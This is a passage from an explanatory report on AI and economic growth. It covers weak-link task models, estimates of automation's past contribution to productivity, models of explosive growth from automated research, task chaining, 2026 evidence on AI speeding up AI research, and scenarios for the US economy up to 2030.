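Charles Jones, one of the three, returned to the idea in his 2026 essay, writing that a computer can invert a matrix (a table of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In a talk in May 2026, he used the iPhone as an example. Apple has to design, make, market and sell it and look after customers, and failure at any of these steps greatly reduces the phone's value. Jones suggested that making 17 of the 20 links in a chain infinitely strong could have only modest effects.

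### How much would an unlimited supply add?

The CES function from the task models puts numbers on this. It is simplest when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5. Let s be the share of spending that goes to the tasks AI will do. Then

old output ÷ new output = s × (old ÷ new quantity of AI tasks) + (1 − s) × (old ÷ new quantity of other tasks)

If AI supplies its tasks without limit, the first term falls to zero. If the quantity of other tasks stays the same, the right-hand side becomes 1 − s, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). If labour is the only input and the workers AI replaces move to the other tasks, the quantity of those tasks also rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s)².

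Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. Unlimited software would therefore raise output by 2.0 percent (1/0.98) if workers stayed in their current tasks and by 4.1 percent if they moved to other tasks. An unlimited supply of half of all tasks would double output in the first case and quadruple it in the second.

For other values of σ below 1, the exponent on 1/(1 − s) is σ/(1 − σ) if workers stay put and 1/(1 − σ) if they move. Each cell in the table gives the gain without worker movement, then with it.

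| Tasks in unlimited supply | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of spending) | 0.9% / 2.9% | 2.0% / 4.1% | 6.2% / 8.4% |
| A third of all tasks | 19% / 78% | 50% / 125% | 238% / 406% |
| Half of all tasks | 35% / 169% | 100% / 300% | 700% / 1,500% |

At σ = 1 or above, no task is essential and the gain has no limit.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an example from Jones's essay in which AI replaces all cognitive labour and GDP rises by only 19 percent. The formula gives this result if cognitive workers earn a third of GDP, σ is 0.3 and the displaced workers produce nothing afterwards. If they instead moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the number of workers there, GDP would rise by 48 percent with no new buildings or equipment, and by more once firms had built more equipment.

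The limit is also less strict than the example of the 17 links makes it seem. If all 20 links had equal shares of spending, perfecting 17 would more than double output at σ = 0.3, even if no workers moved between links. Another reason the software figure may be too low is that it covers only the work that software does now. If programs cost nothing, firms would also use them for work that people still do by hand.

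At σ = 0.5, an unlimited supply of a task that accounts for 2 percent of spending raises output by 2 percent, but losing 90 percent of that task reduces output by 15 percent. For this reason, Jones thinks weak links could delay AI's benefits and bring its risks forward. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system.

### Why computers did not take a growing share of income

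Computing has become vastly cheaper, yet the share of US income that goes to owners of computers has fallen since 2000. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that this share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 percent.

This is what a σ below 1 implies. When the price of computing falls, people buy more of it, but not enough to keep their total spending on it from falling, because an extra calculation is worth little if somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

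New uses, by contrast, raise computers' share of income. When firms started using computers for stock control or plane tickets, computers took over part of the spending on those tasks. If the price of computing fell a hundredfold and nobody found a new use for it, its share at σ = 0.3 would shrink to about a twenty-fifth of its old level. The actual share fell by less than a third. Either new uses offset most of the effect of the fall in price, or σ is closer to 1 than Jones and Tonetti assume. Their data on computers are from 2024, before much of the boom in data centres.

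### How much of past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti used the same reasoning to estimate how much automation has contributed to US growth since 1950. In their task model, capital and labour can both improve at any rate, and σ is 0.3.

Switching a task from labour to capital adds nothing to productivity at the moment of the switch, because firms switch as soon as the two cost the same. The gain comes in later years, as machines improve while people would have worked at much the same speed as before. Jones and Tonetti therefore divide growth in total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

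TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (capital's productivity growth − labour's productivity growth)

Here, productivity means how much of a task one hour of work or one machine can do. The baseline is how fast TFP would grow if machines improved no faster than people.

The baseline estimate for private business starts with the growth in labour's effective contribution to output, which was 2.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks as machines took over the rest contributed to this growth. The effect equals the automation rate (the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year) divided by 1 − σ. The automation rate was 1.7 percent, so concentration added about 2.4 percent a year (1.7 ÷ 0.7). Subtracting this from 2.3 percent leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent, so people hardly improved at the tasks they kept, unless something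 else was reducing TFP.

TFP actually grew by 1.2 percent a year, so the faster improvement of machines has to account for 1.3 percentage points (pp). Capital earned 35 percent of income, so its productivity must have grown about 3.6 pp a year faster than labour's. The gap was also at least 3.2 pp in each of the five industries studied, and reached 9.5 pp in computer manufacturing.

These figures are minimums only if the tasks machines take over next require, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. Jones and Tonetti base this assumption on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at what people find hard, such as chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. If firms instead automated many quick tasks first, concentration would explain less of the growth and the true gap could be smaller.

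No official statistics show when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. For each industry, they had it list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do, such as engine assembly or fitting tyres in car manufacturing, and estimate how far each had been automated at ten-year intervals. They then averaged the estimates. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The published instructions for the car industry refer to the fraction of farms that had automated a task, presumably left over from the agriculture version.

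With these estimates, Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42 percent, because ever-better machines would have been doing the same tasks. TFP would have grown about 1 percentage point a year more slowly, an 87 percent reduction in its growth. In the four industries where they froze automation in 1987 instead, the loss ranged from 20 percent of TFP growth in computers to 57 percent in cars.

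The counterfactual assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as fast without being able to use them for new tasks. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that this is unlikely, but the assumption isolates the effect of spreading machines to more tasks. Their answer also depends on what counts as automation. Automation contributes nothing to growth if it means only the moment a task switches to machines, but it accounts for most growth when measured by the freeze. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, puts the share of past growth due to automation at around half.

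The weakest part of Jones and Tonetti's results is the ChatGPT data, which they called the key "weak link" in their January 2026 draft. If the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap for private business falls from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points. The results are less sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.1, freezing automation removes 57 percent of TFP growth. At σ = 0.5, it removes 134 percent, which means productivity would have fallen. The January draft put the gap at 5 percentage points or more and found that freezing automation removed essentially all TFP growth. The March version reduced both figures.

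### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. Higher output pays for more research, which improves machines and lets them take over more tasks, which raises output again. They ran the model from 2020 with two speeds of improvement.

In the first simulation, AI continues past patterns, so machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, income is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. The economy still needs the tasks that people do, and people improve at them by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by judgement.

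In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, which is impossible in a real economy, so the model breaks down at that point. Simulated growth is already 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual long-run rate. US output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since 2019, so the economy has not followed this path so far.

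The explosion also requires machines to take over every essential task in the end. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the first simulation, nobody could tell these two futures apart for about 75 years, because growth rises slowly in both.

The first simulation is also less modest than its early decades suggest. Jones and Tonetti also have a middle case, in which the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. There, growth depends on a number, Φ, that measures how strongly better ideas and machines lead to further ones. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at

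Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

Past patterns give Φ = 0.95. With population growth of 1 percent, growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year, though this would take far longer than a century. At Φ = 0.90, it would reach 9 percent, and at values above 1, it would keep accelerating indefinitely. The historical data are not precise enough to distinguish these values, so the simulation is a better guide to the next few decades than to the distant future.

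Jones and Tonetti have revised the figures since March. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth on the slow path is about 0.1 percentage points higher than before. On the fast path, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the rapid growth in the number of transistors on a chip, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. A version of the paper that a critic discussed in July uses a σ of 0.2 instead of 0.3, which makes weak links hold back growth even more.

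### Is σ really so low?

Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 on studies of substitution between capital and labour, because few studies measure substitution between tasks. Gechert and colleagues (2022) review many estimates and find an average of 0.3. Young (2025) finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) find 0.5 to 0.7.

Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ between tasks. When capital gets cheaper, firms use more of it in tasks it already does and also give it tasks people used to do. The studies measure both responses together, but σ covers only the first. The argument is sound if the task model is right, but by the same reasoning, a σ of 0.5 would also be consistent with two of the three studies. As the table shows, the choice between 0.3 and 0.5 makes a large difference when AI takes over many tasks.

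Some economists and AI researchers think σ could be above 1. Barnett argued in 2025 that if remote work can easily replace in-person work, a huge increase in remote work by AI would raise output enormously. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* objects that a high σ today does not rule out a bottleneck later. Restaurants, for example, can replace waiters with an ordering app but still need cooks, so as they replace more in-person work, cooking makes up more of what remains. A σ measured while there were still many waiters to replace would therefore be too high for predicting what happens after they are gone.

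The same problem applies to low estimates. Firms have never had an almost unlimited supply of cognitive work, so no past estimate shows how well they could use it to get round a shortage of something else. A builder with unlimited free design work might find a way to wire a house with far fewer electricians. Jones and Tonetti would count this as a new procedure for the same task. In their example, tilling the soil is one task, whether farmers do it by hand, with an ox and plough or with a satellite-guided tractor. In their model, many ways round a bottleneck therefore count as faster automation and leave σ unchanged.

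### Could automation come much faster?

The blogger Bayesian Investor, who wrote the July critique, thinks the automation rate matters far more than σ. Once machines do the bottleneck tasks too, human labour no longer limits growth, whatever σ is. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some work for decades, such as helping a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and teaching kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects that by about 2030 AI and general-purpose robots will outperform people at any such task that growth requires, and that growth will be at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

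The critique is right that the historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023, can reveal little about today's AI. But the evidence that physical work will change suddenly is weaker. Bayesian Investor extrapolates from rapid progress on software tasks to robots and argues that the remaining problems are mostly ordinary engineering ones. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Even once a machine can do a task, firms have to build enough of them, and Bayesian Investor accepts that energy and other limits would still restrain growth.

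Some human tasks may not matter for growth at all. Restrepo (2025), as summarised in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), uses the word bottleneck only for tasks that must expand as the economy grows. Jones and Tonetti list professional sport among the tasks that people will keep, but an economy could probably grow tenfold without ten times as many footballers. Food and energy are much harder to do without. In Restrepo's model of an economy with human-level AI, machines eventually do all the bottleneck tasks. In a CES function with σ below 1, by contrast, every task limits output, including sport.

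Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions how the model represents innovation. In the model, each new idea improves machines across tasks in a fixed pattern, but real companies have the strongest reasons to work on whatever is holding them back. For example, when electricians become scarce and expensive, inventing a robot that can wire a building becomes more profitable.

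*Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, models this idea mathematically. In the model, machines learn from the data they produce while working. If tasks are complements, firms put more capital into tasks where machines have little data, because those tasks limit output. The machines then collect data there and improve, so those tasks stop limiting output and automation keeps advancing to others. The process would be slow for tasks where data are expensive to collect, such as caring for patients, or where mistakes are dangerous.

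Coey also proposes counting AI agents as digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment. In Jones and Tonetti's model, such agents would be a kind of capital, which can already replace labour completely in any task it is good at. Digital workers would therefore change the results only if they spread faster or did tasks that other machines cannot. His suggestion that people and AI do bottleneck tasks together departs further from the model, because better AI would then also make workers more productive at the tasks they keep. The assumed 0.5 percent a year could then be far too low. Coey accepts that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

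Jones and Tonetti answer part of this criticism with their second simulation. They describe their two simulations as opposite extremes and expect reality to be a mix of them. Jones thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. The dispute with the optimists is mainly about whether the large changes take five years or thirty.

### Chains of tasks

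A firm can also reorganise its work so that a bottleneck matters less. In most task models, the firm decides separately for each task whether a person or a machine should do it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, instead model work as a sequence of necessary steps. A data scientist, for example, defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. In what they call a chain, AI can do several consecutive steps, with a person checking only the last result.

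Having AI do several steps in a row saves checking time, because a person can check them all at once. Suppose a job has five steps, each of which takes a person 25 minutes. Checking AI's work takes 20 minutes, whether it has done one step or all five. If the result is wrong, AI starts again and the person checks again. AI's own time is not counted.

If AI gets each step right 75 percent of the time, a single step takes an average of about 27 minutes of checking (20 ÷ 0.75), which is slower than doing it by hand. But a chain of two steps takes about 36 minutes (20 ÷ 0.75²), compared with 50 by hand. The firm should therefore give both steps to AI, even though a person is faster at each one separately. So a step that looks like a bottleneck on its own may not be one when AI does it as part of a chain.

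The gains also come in jumps. The next table shows the least human time the five steps can take with any combination of chains and manual work.

| AI's success rate on each step | Human time for all five steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 125 minutes |
| 60% | 125 minutes |
| 70% | 99 minutes |
| 80% | 61 minutes |
| 90% | 34 minutes |

Below about 63 percent, better AI saves no time. Above that, the time needed falls quickly as longer chains become worthwhile. Extrapolating from the first two rows would miss the whole gain. Demirer and colleagues suggest that such jumps could help explain the productivity J-curve, since firms may see little benefit from AI until it is reliable enough for them to reorganise their work.

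The order of the steps in a job matters as much as how many of them AI can do. If AI can do the first, third and fifth steps but a person must do the second and fourth, no two AI steps are adjacent, so they cannot form a chain. Two jobs with the same exposure to AI can therefore have very different gains, which the forecasts based on exposure miss. Over a longer period, firms can change who does which steps. They might combine the remaining human steps into one job, but a worker with more skills costs more, and splitting the steps among several people adds time at each handoff.

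To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of AI exposure with data on how people use Anthropic's models. They took the order of steps from business processes that practitioners had documented, and used a language model to order the tasks in the O*NET database. The steps that AI does were next to each other more often than expected by chance. Among similar steps, AI was also more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it did. AI did fewer of the exposed steps where they were scattered. These patterns fit the theory, but they don't measure how much more people produce with AI.

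The theory still allows for weak links. Under some additional assumptions, adding up all the firms gives a CES function for the whole economy, like the one Jones and Tonetti use. But a task in that function may be a whole chain, and the number of tasks that need a person can fall suddenly when AI becomes more reliable.

Within a chain of steps, the last check becomes the weak link. Even with perfect AI, the five steps in the example would take 20 minutes of human time, so one worker could do at most 6.25 times as much as by hand. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* goes further and calls the cost of human verification the true bottleneck to growth. Firms can check less, as the software company in He and colleagues' study did when its reviewers fell behind, but then they have to accept the mistakes that get through.

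## Could AI that does research raise the growth rate itself?

In the task models, AI is mostly a cheaper way to produce what the economy already makes, so automating a task raises productivity only once. AI that does research could keep producing new ideas that each raise productivity further. Whether growth would then speed up permanently depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much of the research still needs people.

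### How research produces growth

Economists usually study this question with semi-endogenous growth models, in which ideas drive growth but get harder to find. The central equation is the idea production function:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is productivity, which stands for all the useful ideas found so far. R is research effort, for example the number of scientists and engineers, and c is a constant. If the exponent λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery, because some of them find the same things. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep productivity growing at the same rate forever.

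*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) finds that β is well above zero. It measures research effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. US research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s by this measure, but productivity growth has not sped up. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper finds similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine.

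For growth to stay constant, research effort has to rise fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty:

long-run growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of research effort

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a value of about 0.32 for λ ÷ β, taken from the data of Bloom and colleagues. US research effort grew by about 4.3 percent a year, which at that ratio implies productivity growth of about 1.4 percent a year. As long as people do the research, research effort cannot outgrow the population forever.

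Suppose AI doubles research effort overnight, and effort then keeps growing by 4.3 percent a year. If λ is 1, productivity growth jumps from 1.4 to 2.8 percent a year. But researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner, so growth falls to 2.0 percent after ten years and 1.5 percent after fifty. Productivity ends up about 25 percent higher than it would otherwise have been (2^0.32 = 1.25), but its growth rate returns to 1.4 percent.

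### When output pays for the research

The growth rate can rise permanently only if research effort keeps growing at a faster rate. Machines make this possible because firms can buy more of them as output rises, which they can't do with people. The additional machines produce more ideas, which raise output again.

If production and research are both Cobb-Douglas (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1), the strength of this feedback is

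capital's share of production + machines' share of research × (λ ÷ β)

Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on how much output rises in the next round after output and the stock of machines rise by 1 percent. If it rises by less than 1 percent, each increase is smaller than the last and growth settles at a steady rate. If it rises by more than 1 percent, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations.

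| Machines' share of production | Machines' share of research | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A third | None | 0.33 |
| A third | All | 0.65 |
| 70% | All | 1.02 |
| All | None | 1.00 |
| All | All | 1.32 |

If AI did all the research but machines did no more of the production than they do now, growth would therefore not explode, but its long-run rate would still rise. With population growth of 1 percent, output per person would grow by about 0.9 percent a year, compared with 0.5 percent if people did the research. Both figures are below today's 2 percent because, in this calculation, research no longer takes a rising share of the economy's resources.

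When the feedback is exactly 1, growth is steady but can be very fast, because machines can build more machines even if the population isn't growing. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of full automation and concludes that automating production alone would have dramatic effects.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, whose chapter on AI came out in its final form in 2019, derived an equivalent condition for explosive growth. They also studied research in which every task is essential (σ below 1). Suppose machines take over the same percentage of the remaining human research tasks every year. Researchers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and once machine work is plentiful, effective research effort grows at the rate

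growth in the number of researchers + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and σ is 0.5, then research effort grows by 5 percent a year and productivity by 1.6 percent. Doubling the automation rate raises productivity growth to 2.9 percent. Growth remains steady at this higher rate because people still do some of the research. Past automation may have worked the same way, since growth stayed steady while computers took over more and more of scientists' calculations.

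The limit disappears when machines do every task. In Jones and Tonetti's summary, explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Automating research alone could also be enough if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose more slowly. If capital's share is a third, this would require λ ÷ β to be above 0.67, about twice its value for the US economy.

### Models in which growth explodes

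Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30 percent above its previous peak in a single year. In their main argument, AI can replace workers throughout the economy, so investment can increase the supply of labour as well as machines. If doubling all inputs doubles output, the feedback is 1.32, above the threshold of 1 at which growth explodes. Growth would still explode if doubling the inputs raised output by only about 60 percent, an exponent of 0.68.

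Their second argument does without new ideas. In a model with no technical progress, investment builds AI workers and ordinary capital, and growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ (share of output invested)^(10/7) × $150,000

They estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. At that cost, the economy would have to invest about 20 percent of its output, which Western countries have often done. At $30,000 per AI worker, it would have to invest about a third of its output, and at $150,000 all of it. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by far more than a factor of ten, so this argument is weaker than the first. Both arguments also require AI that can do nearly everything a worker does, including physical work.

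Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against high confidence in this figure because it depends on using the models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

GATE, a model that Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI published in 2025, adds the development of AI itself. Investors decide how much to spend on chips and better software, which together determine how many tasks AI can do. Automation raises output, which pays for more chips. GATE is the model in Cunningham's list with growth of 30 percent a year. It accounts for the cost of expanding investment quickly, but its result depends on the assumption that more computing power will keep automating tasks until none are left. Nobody knows how much computing power that would take, or whether computing power alone would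 be enough.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows how several weak feedback loops can add up to a strong one. It models research as a network in which progress in one field helps the others. Growth explodes if these links and the extra research funded by higher output together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

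For example, suppose that 1 percent better software leads AI researchers to improve software by a further 0.8 percent. Each round of improvement is smaller than the last, so an initial gain of 1 percent eventually adds up to 5 percent. But better software also helps to design chips. If each 1 percent gain in software makes chips 0.3 percent better, the 5 percent gain improves them by 1.5 percent. If each 1 percent gain in chips makes software 0.8 percent better, software improves by another 1.2 percent. That is more than the initial 1 percent, so progress accelerates, although neither field could have sustained it alone.

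Davidson and colleagues run a simulation based on trends in AI progress, assuming that machines do all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over further tasks fast enough, so the speed of automation is the critical assumption.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives odds of about 50 percent that the feedback loop from better software alone would sustain accelerating progress, 65 percent for the loop from better chip technology and 80 percent for the loop from producing more chips. These odds are the researchers' own judgements, and they refer to progress in AI, which could accelerate for years before growth in the whole economy did.

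### Experiments, factories and regulators

Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, divides research into tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises his argument that the steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit how much AI can speed up discovery. A chemist may get a thousand good hypotheses from AI in an afternoon but still have to synthesise and test the compounds.

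Suppose, in the formulas for weak links, that thinking makes up half of research costs and laboratory work the other half, with σ at 0.5. An unlimited supply of thinking then doubles research effort if the amount of laboratory work stays the same. As the idea production function showed earlier, doubling effort leaves productivity 25 percent higher, and growth returns to its old rate. If the researchers whom AI replaced all moved into the laboratory and were as useful there, effort would quadruple and productivity would end up 56 percent higher, so the gain is large in both cases but not explosive.

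Research on AI needs few test tubes, but it does need computing power to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour, progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast. To double the speed of progress without more computing power, AI would have to multiply effective labour by 3.5. This formula assumes that enough labour can make up for a lack of computing power. If it can't, the limit is stricter.

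The optimists reply that AI can ease bottlenecks by designing experiments that need fewer trials, and that better robots could do the laboratory work. Erdil and Besiroglu also object that many sceptics name a bottleneck without estimating how much growth it would still allow. The criticism is fair, because an economy short of energy or land might still grow at 10 percent a year. But they concede that shortages of land, energy and capital are a real source of uncertainty.

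Regulators could also slow AI down, for example by requiring long trials for new drugs or limiting the use of robots around people. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that this would probably require lasting cooperation between countries, because any country that allowed more AI would have a lot to gain. Slow adoption is a stronger objection to rapid growth in the next decade, because it doesn't depend on international agreement. A hospital, for example, could wait five years before changing how it works.

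Competition could make research less ambitious. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, AI makes it easier for firms to combine distant ideas, but also helps rivals replace new products sooner. Up to a point, automating more research tasks leads firms to try more radical ideas. Beyond that point, they may switch to small improvements, because a radical invention would not earn money long enough to justify the risk. Society's knowledge may still grow faster, because the small improvements arrive more often.

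### What happened to research in 2026

The evidence from 2026 comes mostly from AI companies, where researchers have the best tools and their experiments run on computers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough study so far. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

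Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier pace on an index of benchmark scores, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning in full.

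Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up progress. Counting that computing power separately reduces AI's share to less than half. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power for training models did not explain the change, but Tadepalli's point is about computing power for research. If he is right, the feedback is weaker than METR's figure suggests, because the company has to keep paying for more chips.

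METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the idea production function also predicts a single doubling of speed after a one-time boost to research effort. One year of data cannot distinguish compounding acceleration from a one-time boost, because it cannot show whether the pace keeps rising after the easier discoveries have been made.

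A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion about Google DeepMind's own work. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating parts of it and people remained involved. This is what one would expect from Benjamin Jones's argument. By late November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The models may have improved in the meantime, but an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement.

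Even the higher estimate for Anthropic is about how fast AI improves, and the economy gains only when people use the better models. In Merali's experiment, each year of model progress cut the time for professional tasks by about 8 percent. If progress were twice as fast, each year would cut it by about 15 percent. Productivity gains would come sooner, but firms would still need time to reorganise, and faster progress in AI does not by itself speed up research on batteries or medicines.

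AI has proved conjectures that had been open for decades, which makes it hard to argue that AI can only do routine research.

Mathematics has almost none of the bottlenecks that slow other sciences, because mathematicians don't need laboratories or patients. Fast progress in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how much AI will speed up research that depends on experiments.

In the natural sciences, the results are mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues (2026) in which scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63 percent. Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, and the number of useful ideas does not rise in proportion to the number of papers. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite research finding that AI speeds up drug discovery most for moderately novel drugs and for companies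 with enough expertise to recognise false leads. However, after the AI model AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of proteins, basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown, which widened the range of topics.

### Can a ten-year forecast leave science out?

Acemoglu left science out of his forecast because he thought large advances were unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. We can test this with the idea production function. The next table assumes that AI raises research effort across the economy once, at the start of the decade, and that effort otherwise grows by 4.3 percent a year. It shows how much higher total factor productivity (TFP) would be after ten years, depending on how long new ideas take to reach production.

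| Rise in research effort | TFP gain, no delay | TFP gain, five-year delay | TFP gain, ten-year delay | Long-run TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0 | 3% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0 | 14% |
| 100% | 10% | 5.8% | 0 | 25% |

With a delay of five years, a 10 percent rise in research effort would add about as much as Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent. The calculation attributes all TFP growth to measured research. If research causes only half of that growth, the gains are roughly half as large. They are also smaller if AI's help arrives gradually.

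No one has measured how much AI has raised research effort in the whole economy. A rise of 10 percent within a few years seems plausible, since AI already helps with programming, data analysis and writing in almost every field. Doubling research effort would require AI to relieve the bottlenecks in laboratories and factories as well.

The delay between discovery and use matters just as much and varies widely between fields. A new drug often takes ten years or more to reach patients, so Acemoglu's choice is reasonable for most of medicine, and probably for many new materials. It is much harder to defend for software, because a company can put a better algorithm into use within weeks. A forecast made today should include at least this faster kind of research, even if the gain is a few tenths of a percentage point a year rather than the start of explosive growth.

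## What could happen by 2030, and what do forecasters expect?

The most detailed scenarios for the next few years come from a working paper by Korinek and colleagues, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026. Anthropic sells AI models, so it has an interest in how much people expect from AI. But co-author Charles Jones argues that weak links will delay the gains. The paper describes a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario for the United States. Korinek and colleagues present these as illustrations, not predictions, and assign them no probabilities.

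### How the scenarios work

The model divides workers into two groups. The first is people in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up 62 percent of US workers. The second is everyone else, including electricians and cooks. In the model, AI affects only the tasks of the first group.

When AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms need fewer cognitive workers and more capital, but wages and the capital stock take time to adjust. The capital stock grows only if its owners earn a higher return. Each year, cognitive wages fall by about half the gap between their current level and the level at which firms would employ everyone. While wages remain above that level, firms lay people off.

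An accountant who loses her job can look for work as an electrician, but is much less likely to find it than another accounting job. In the modest scenario, searching outside her old group is 17 percent as effective as searching within it, which matches past data. The figure falls to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, because so many people would be looking at once.

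All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with the same reach and use of AI, then follow different paths to the start of 2030.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects, weighted by wages | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those cases in which people use AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost, in logarithms | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
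| The same fall in percent | 26 to 36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour share before AI | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50 to 90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The 14 percent comes from data on how people use Claude. Korinek and colleagues based the 10 percent on a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. They chose a lower figure because those firms use AI for only some of their work. The figures for 2030 are assumptions. Even the extreme scenario's cost saving of 0.80 is about half the 1.61 that Anthropic's researchers estimated from conversations with Claude.

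Multiplying the first, second, third and fifth rows gives the gain in total factor productivity (TFP):

- modest: 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.72 percent
- substantial: 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.60 = 3.24 percent
- extreme: 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 14.4 percent

The published gains are 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent. The simple product is least accurate for the extreme scenario, where the savings are largest.

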